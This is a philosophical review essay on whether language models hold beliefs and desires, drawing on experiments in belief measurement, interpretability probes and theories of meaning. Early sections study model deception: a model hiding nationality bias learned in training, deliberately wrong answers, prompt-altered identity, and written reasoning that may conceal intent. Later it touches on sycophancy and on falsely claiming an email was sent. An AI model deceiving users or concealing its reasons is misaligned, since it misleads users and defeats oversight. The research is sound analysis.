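|---|---|
| It is writing lines for a character | Whether it drops the claim when the user tells it to stop role-playing |
| It is following an instruction | Whether the claim changes with the wording of the instruction |
| Training has linked the claim to a cue | Whether it makes the claim even when this can't mislead anyone |
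| The prompt has changed what it believes | Whether it keeps to the claim under questioning and relies on it in other tasks |
| It wants the user to believe something false | Whether it adapts the claim to what the user already knows |

The second explanation may apply to a test in which a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says the right answer will help them build a biological weapon, and demands only a single letter in reply. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, which looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to fool the user would presumably have stopped after the letter. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to refuse while still following the format instruction, though they accept that it may have been trying to deceive the user and done it badly.

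Training can also produce deceptive results without any plan to deceive. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalised it for mentioning nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically. It might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect it was a habit, because the training task was so narrow, but say this needs further investigation.

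The fourth explanation is that the prompt changes what the model believes. This is the strangest of the four, because people rarely change their minds about who they are just because someone tells them to. Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a prompt saying that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying that it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, and stopped only when the researchers presented convincing evidence or used prompts similar to those that get models to break their safety rules. By contrast, it almost always dropped the characters in the MASK prompts when they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that the Qwen prompt seems to have changed what Gemini believed.

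Gemini may instead have been obeying the prompt, since its developers train it to keep following prompts over many messages. Smith and colleagues doubt this because telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. This is reasonable, but "you are Qwen" and "pretend you are Qwen" are different instructions, and only the second suggests that there is another identity to go back to. In either case, an observer can't assume that a model has the same beliefs in different conversations.

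### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether attributing beliefs to language models helps to predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. Every case involved something unknown that was either true or false:

- In the medical domain, the model read a profile from an American health survey and had to consider whether the patient had chronic kidney disease.
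- In the social domain, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the werewolves hidden among them, and had to consider whether a certain player was one.
- In the scientific domain, it read about two versions of a survey experiment and had to consider whether the first would produce a higher average result.

Each model answered 16 questions about every case, in separate prompts. Three asked how likely the unknown was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these let the model choose its own standard, and the other 12 set four standards, each worded three ways.

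For example, one prompt told the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%. Another told it that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. A third offered a bet that would gain 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. If $z$ is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when $4z > 1-z$, that is, when $z$ is above 20%. So an agent that only wants to do best on average should treat all three prompts alike.

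Smolin and Wilder supposed that all 16 answers about a case depend on one hidden number, $z$, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For decision $j$, the probability $P_j$ that the model chooses "yes" is given by

$$\ln\frac{P_j}{1-P_j}=\alpha_j+\beta_j\ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The constant $\beta_j$ is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The larger $\beta_j$ is, the more sharply the decision depends on the belief. Together with $\alpha_j$, it fixes the threshold at which "yes" and "no" are equally likely. Suppose the threshold is 20% and the model's degree of belief is 30%. The model will choose "yes" about 75% of the time if $\beta_j$ is 2, and more than 99% of the time if $\beta_j$ is 10. When a prompt asks for a probability, the method assumes that the number the model gives varies randomly around $z$.

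Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants to some of the cases and tested predictions on others they had kept aside. They worked out $z$ from the three answers about likelihood and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then worked out $z$ from the decisions and used it to predict the answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower.

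The restriction on $\beta_j$ is needed because, if any relation between the number and the answers were allowed, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, and successful predictions would not be evidence about belief. Smolin and Wilder also tried adding a second hidden number and using more flexible curves, but neither noticeably improved the predictions.

They then predicted decisions in a wording or domain they had left out when fitting the constants. This is harder because the observer has to work out what a belief of a certain strength implies for a new decision, rather than just learn which answers tend to go together. The predictions remained very accurate for the most capable models but became much worse for weaker ones.

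These results are good evidence that attributing beliefs to capable models helps predict what they do. But a simple risk calculator that compared its estimate with a threshold would also do very well on the medical questions. The language models differ from it because they also do this in the game Werewolf and in survey experiments. The results exclude cases in which any of a model's answers was unreadable. For Llama 3.1 70B, this removed 37% of the Werewolf cases, so its Werewolf score covers only the cases in which all its answers were readable.

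The prompts asked for reasoning before every answer, so a model could have written down an estimate each time and compared it with the standard. Even then, one number would predict all its answers only if its estimates were similar across 16 separate prompts. That similarity would not show whether the model had the belief before it started reasoning or formed it while reasoning.

All the unknowns had yes-or-no answers, and each decision was separate. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model combines many beliefs in a longer plan, as Mara does when she thinks about where the café is, when it opens and how to get there. Smolin and Wilder leave such tasks for future work. The experiment also doesn't show what the models themselves want, because most of the prompts told them what to aim for. Knowing the models' goals made their beliefs easier to measure, just as knowing how much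 Mara valued the cake made her beliefs easier to measure.

### When stated beliefs and decisions differ

For the best models, Smolin and Wilder got over 90% as much predictive success from a single stated probability as from all the other answers. A single stated probability was much less useful for predicting what weaker models would do. This seems to conflict with research they cite by Pal and colleagues (2025), who argue that language models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions. Other studies they cite found that the probabilities models state aren't consistent with the rules of probability.

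Both findings can be right, because a model's stated probabilities can predict its decisions even when it doesn't follow its instructions for acting on them. Suppose a model is told to screen every patient whose risk is 20% or higher, but it declines to screen a patient whose risk it estimates at 30%. If it screens every patient it puts above 40% and nobody below, an observer who has noticed this can predict all its decisions from its estimates. The estimates also show which patients the model thinks are at higher risk.

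Smolin and Wilder found patterns like this in weaker models. These models' thresholds often differed from the instructions and depended on the wording, and many of the models needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. These differences largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models whose thresholds Smolin and Wilder illustrate.

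A model that refuses a good bet may think the event is less likely than it said, or it may be avoiding risk. Smolin and Wilder don't assume the refusal is irrational. An observer could separate the two explanations by changing the stakes and comparing the model's decisions with those it makes when there is no bet.

Models are less reliable when they explain what they did. Friedman and Duede (2026) cite evidence in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that models' accounts of how they reached an answer are often misleading. Nisbett and Wilson found something similar in people. Smith and colleagues accept that a model's written reasoning can be good evidence of deception if it states an intention to deceive. But a model may not write down everything that affects its answer, so the absence of such a statement doesn't prove that the model is honest.

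### Many beliefs but only one desire

Frankish finds it implausible that language models converse as people do, but also implausible that they have no beliefs or desires at all. He takes the interpretationist view, on which an agent has beliefs and desires if attributing them successfully predicts its behavior, because this view gives the models their best chance of having them.

To test whether attributing beliefs to a language model helps predict its answers, Frankish asked ChatGPT about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then answered that he wasn't in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan who wanted to see where he married should go there. An observer could hardly have predicted all these answers without attributing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv. The method isn't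 perfect, since in another trial ChatGPT answered that the wedding was in Paris, but Frankish concludes that models have many beliefs.

It is hard to say what ChatGPT wants. People answer questions because they want to inform or help someone, and they have such desires because they are social creatures who depend on one another. Frankish sees no reason to attribute these desires to a language model, because it has no needs that it could meet by informing anyone. But if ChatGPT has no desires, it has no reason to say anything, so it makes no sense to treat its answers as actions.

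Frankish attributes a single desire to language models, the desire to play what he calls the chat game. A player receives text from an unknown source and has to reply in a way that is informative, true, relevant and clear, unless the instructions change these rules, for example by asking for a story. He compares this with a chess computer, which we can predict by saying that it wants to play chess, without adding that it enjoys the game or longs to beat us. On his account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the chat game and believed this was a good move, since it thought Balzac had married there. Frankish calls language models "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning that they have plenty of beliefs but hardly any desires.

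One could object that the same game would also explain human conversation. Frankish replies that people do more than talk, and that we need to attribute a wider range of desires to them to explain how their words and other actions fit together. This was a good reply when chatbots could only produce text, but Friedman and Duede describe newer systems that can run code and send emails. A player of the chat game could answer "I've sent it" without sending anything. If a system usually does send the email, and tries another address when the first one fails, we can predict its behaviour better by assuming it wants the email to arrive than by assuming it wants to produce a suitable reply.

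Frankish's argument from needs isn't decisive either. In Dennett's method, an observer uses a system's purpose as well as its needs to work out what it ought to want. Developers design chatbots to help people. If a designer's purpose can give a chess computer a desire to play chess, it is hard to see why it couldn't give a chatbot a desire to help. Such a desire might be very different from a person's, and a chatbot's goal of getting one email sent might last only as long as the conversation.

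### Whether a model's words mean anything

When a user takes ChatGPT's answer about Berdychiv as a sign of what it believes, they assume that the answer means something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that it doesn't, because words have meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and language models don't have them.

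In their main example, Sita sees something stuck in the window. She thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat. Everyone else can see this, so they take her to be talking about a cricket bat and think what she said is true. But most people considering the example would probably judge that she said something false, because she meant the animal. If a model produced the same sentence without meaning either kind of bat, nothing would settle which of the two the sentence was about.

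For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, it is enough that Sita's thought about the animal leads her to say the sentence. She doesn't have to think about meanings first. They argue that nothing like this happens in a language model, partly because the model turns "bat" into the same string of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about, and partly because training teaches it only to predict text. They think that if the model has any intentions, it intends to predict the next piece of text.

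Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* explains that a word starts out with the same numbers everywhere, but the model then updates them in many steps, using the words before it. By the end, the numbers for "bat" can differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket. This doesn't show that the model means the animal when it uses "bat" in the sentence about caves, but it removes one reason to think that it couldn't.

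Another reply is that models can borrow meanings by deferring to other speakers, as Burge's patient did with "arthritis". Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen imagine that Lucy learns the name "Peano" from an unreliable website, which credits the mathematician with a proof that was really Gödel's. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing true about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model can refer to Peano in the same way, because it learned the name from people who used it for him.

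Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that deferring also requires an intention. They cite the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen think the required intention is so slight that a model might have it, though they admit they have no clear argument that it does.

We could look for such an intention in how a model responds to correction, as we did with Burge's patient. But models tend to agree too readily with their users. If a model gives up its use of a word whenever anyone objects, then its accepting a doctor's correction is only weak evidence of deference. The evidence would be stronger if the model accepted the doctor's correction but rejected a bad one.

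Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, consider how far we can explain what a language model writes without attributing beliefs or desires to it. Even when the text is new, it might inherit its meaning from the human writing the model learned from, much as a photocopy does from the original. But models can introduce new names for new things. If a user asks for a name for a cake they have just invented, and the model suggests one and goes on using it, no earlier text used that name for that cake. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that a model with beliefs, desires and intentions could do this, and that interpretationists can therefore explain it easily.

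They also stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. This makes the conclusion easier to accept but less impressive. Having beliefs in this sense doesn't imply that a chatbot feels anything or understands its users as a friend would.

Worden rejects even this modest conclusion. He says a language model has no beliefs because everything that happens inside it is digital electronics. This is a poor argument by itself, because everything that happens inside a brain is chemistry and electrical activity, and people still have beliefs. His better argument is that a model can switch from one set of assumptions to another halfway through an answer if doing so produces plausible text. He thinks this explains why models often state falsehoods as facts. If he were right about capable models, their answers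 to differently worded questions should often conflict, but Smolin and Wilder found that they were mostly consistent.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can record everything that happens inside a language model while it produces an answer, which they can't do with a person. Goldstein and Levinstein use such evidence to argue that models represent the world. They argue that language models meet the conditions set by several different theories of representation: a model's internal states carry information about the world, affect what it does, support familiar kinds of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection.

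One of their examples is a model that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers then trained a probe, a second, simpler program that predicts some fact from a model's internal states. This one classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, and was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model also tended to choose legal moves. There are far too many possible games for it to have memorised them all, so it seems to have kept track of the board.

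Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these also have to guide action. They think the main question is whether a model's outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the model pursuing goals. Models' behaviour in games suggests that some of them pursue goals, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't consider the evidence decisive.

Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can find beliefs without a careful study of behaviour. A probe that can tell which sentences a model treats as true might be detecting the ones the model believes or the ones experts widely accept, since these are mostly the same sentences. Its success may also depend on its training examples. One early probe trained on positive statements failed on sentences containing "not". Later probes did better, but some of that work suggests that models track truth in two different ways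 at once, which is hard to compare with human belief.

They also ask how a probe could distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for some practical purpose. For example, Mara may think her train will probably be on time but plan her journey as if it will be late, because missing her connection would be a disaster. If nothing depended on the connection, she would plan differently. Beliefs should change with the evidence and stay the same from one situation to another, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. An observer therefore has to vary the evidence and the stakes separately to tell them apart.

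Smolin and Wilder's experiment goes some way towards this. Their prompts varied how bad it was to miss a case, from twice to 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and a single degree of belief still predicted a capable model's decisions well. In the strongest model they illustrate, the model's thresholds also stayed close to the ones in the instructions. If higher stakes had made it treat the disease as more likely, its thresholds should have moved away from those in the instructions.

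Friedman and Duede raise a similar problem about intentions. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, researchers can find signs that it has chosen "hat" to end a line before it reaches the end. But the alternative "cat" still affects what it writes. The philosopher Williams takes this as a sign that the model isn't committed to "hat" in the way a person is committed to an intention. Friedman and Duede point out that people often keep a second plan open in case the first fails, and that the second plan affects how they carry out the first. Looking only at the model's internal states won't show which description is better. An observer could also change the task so that "hat" no longer fits, and see whether the model switches smoothly to "cat".

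Friedman and Duede compare studying only a model's parts to studying an ostrich feather and hoping to discover flight. They recommend first observing how a model behaves when researchers vary its training, its instructions, the kind of request, its tools and the earlier conversation. This is sensible, because researchers can't use a probe to find a belief until they have decided what a belief would do. But a realist could still use evidence from inside the model to check that it isn't like Bennett's imagined animal, which has a separate mechanism behind each response.

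### Which entity has the belief

If ChatGPT answers "Berdychiv" in one conversation and "Paris" in another, it isn't obvious that any single thing has contradicted itself. The believer might be the underlying model, which is the same in every conversation. It might instead be the model as it runs in one conversation, or a persona, such as Gemini acting as Qwen. Frankish denies that the believer is a model in the abstract, because abstract things can't cause anything. He assumes it is a copy running on a server, but allows that there might be a new agent in each chat.

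Smolin and Wilder tested how much beliefs depend on the conversation in Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. They had each model reason about the unknown five times separately for each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece of reasoning five times and asked for a probability, which gave 750 probabilities per model in each domain. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning it started from.

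Another test measured how well a model's decisions could be predicted from its stated probabilities, and its stated probabilities from its decisions. The predictions still worked to some extent when the decisions and probabilities came from different pieces of reasoning about the same case, so a model tends to have the same beliefs across conversations. But they were generally better, and sometimes much better, when both came from the same piece of reasoning.

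Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to attribute beliefs to one conversation rather than to the model as a whole. Like a model, a person who thinks about a case twice may reach two different conclusions, but the person can remember the first while considering the second. A model usually can't remember one conversation during another, so conflicting answers from two conversations are more like a disagreement between two people with the same education than like one person's inconsistency.

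The experiment didn't test personas. Researchers could do so by giving a model several personas, using each in many conversations, and checking whether answers agree more within a persona than between personas. The result might differ from belief to belief. The Qwen prompt changed what Gemini said about its own identity, but it may not have changed what Gemini would say about kidney disease.

The observer therefore has to decide what they want to predict. To find out what a model tends to believe about a patient, they should ask in several new conversations and look at the spread of answers. To predict what it will do next in a conversation where it has already reached a conclusion, they should ask in that conversation, because it may reach a different conclusion in a new one.
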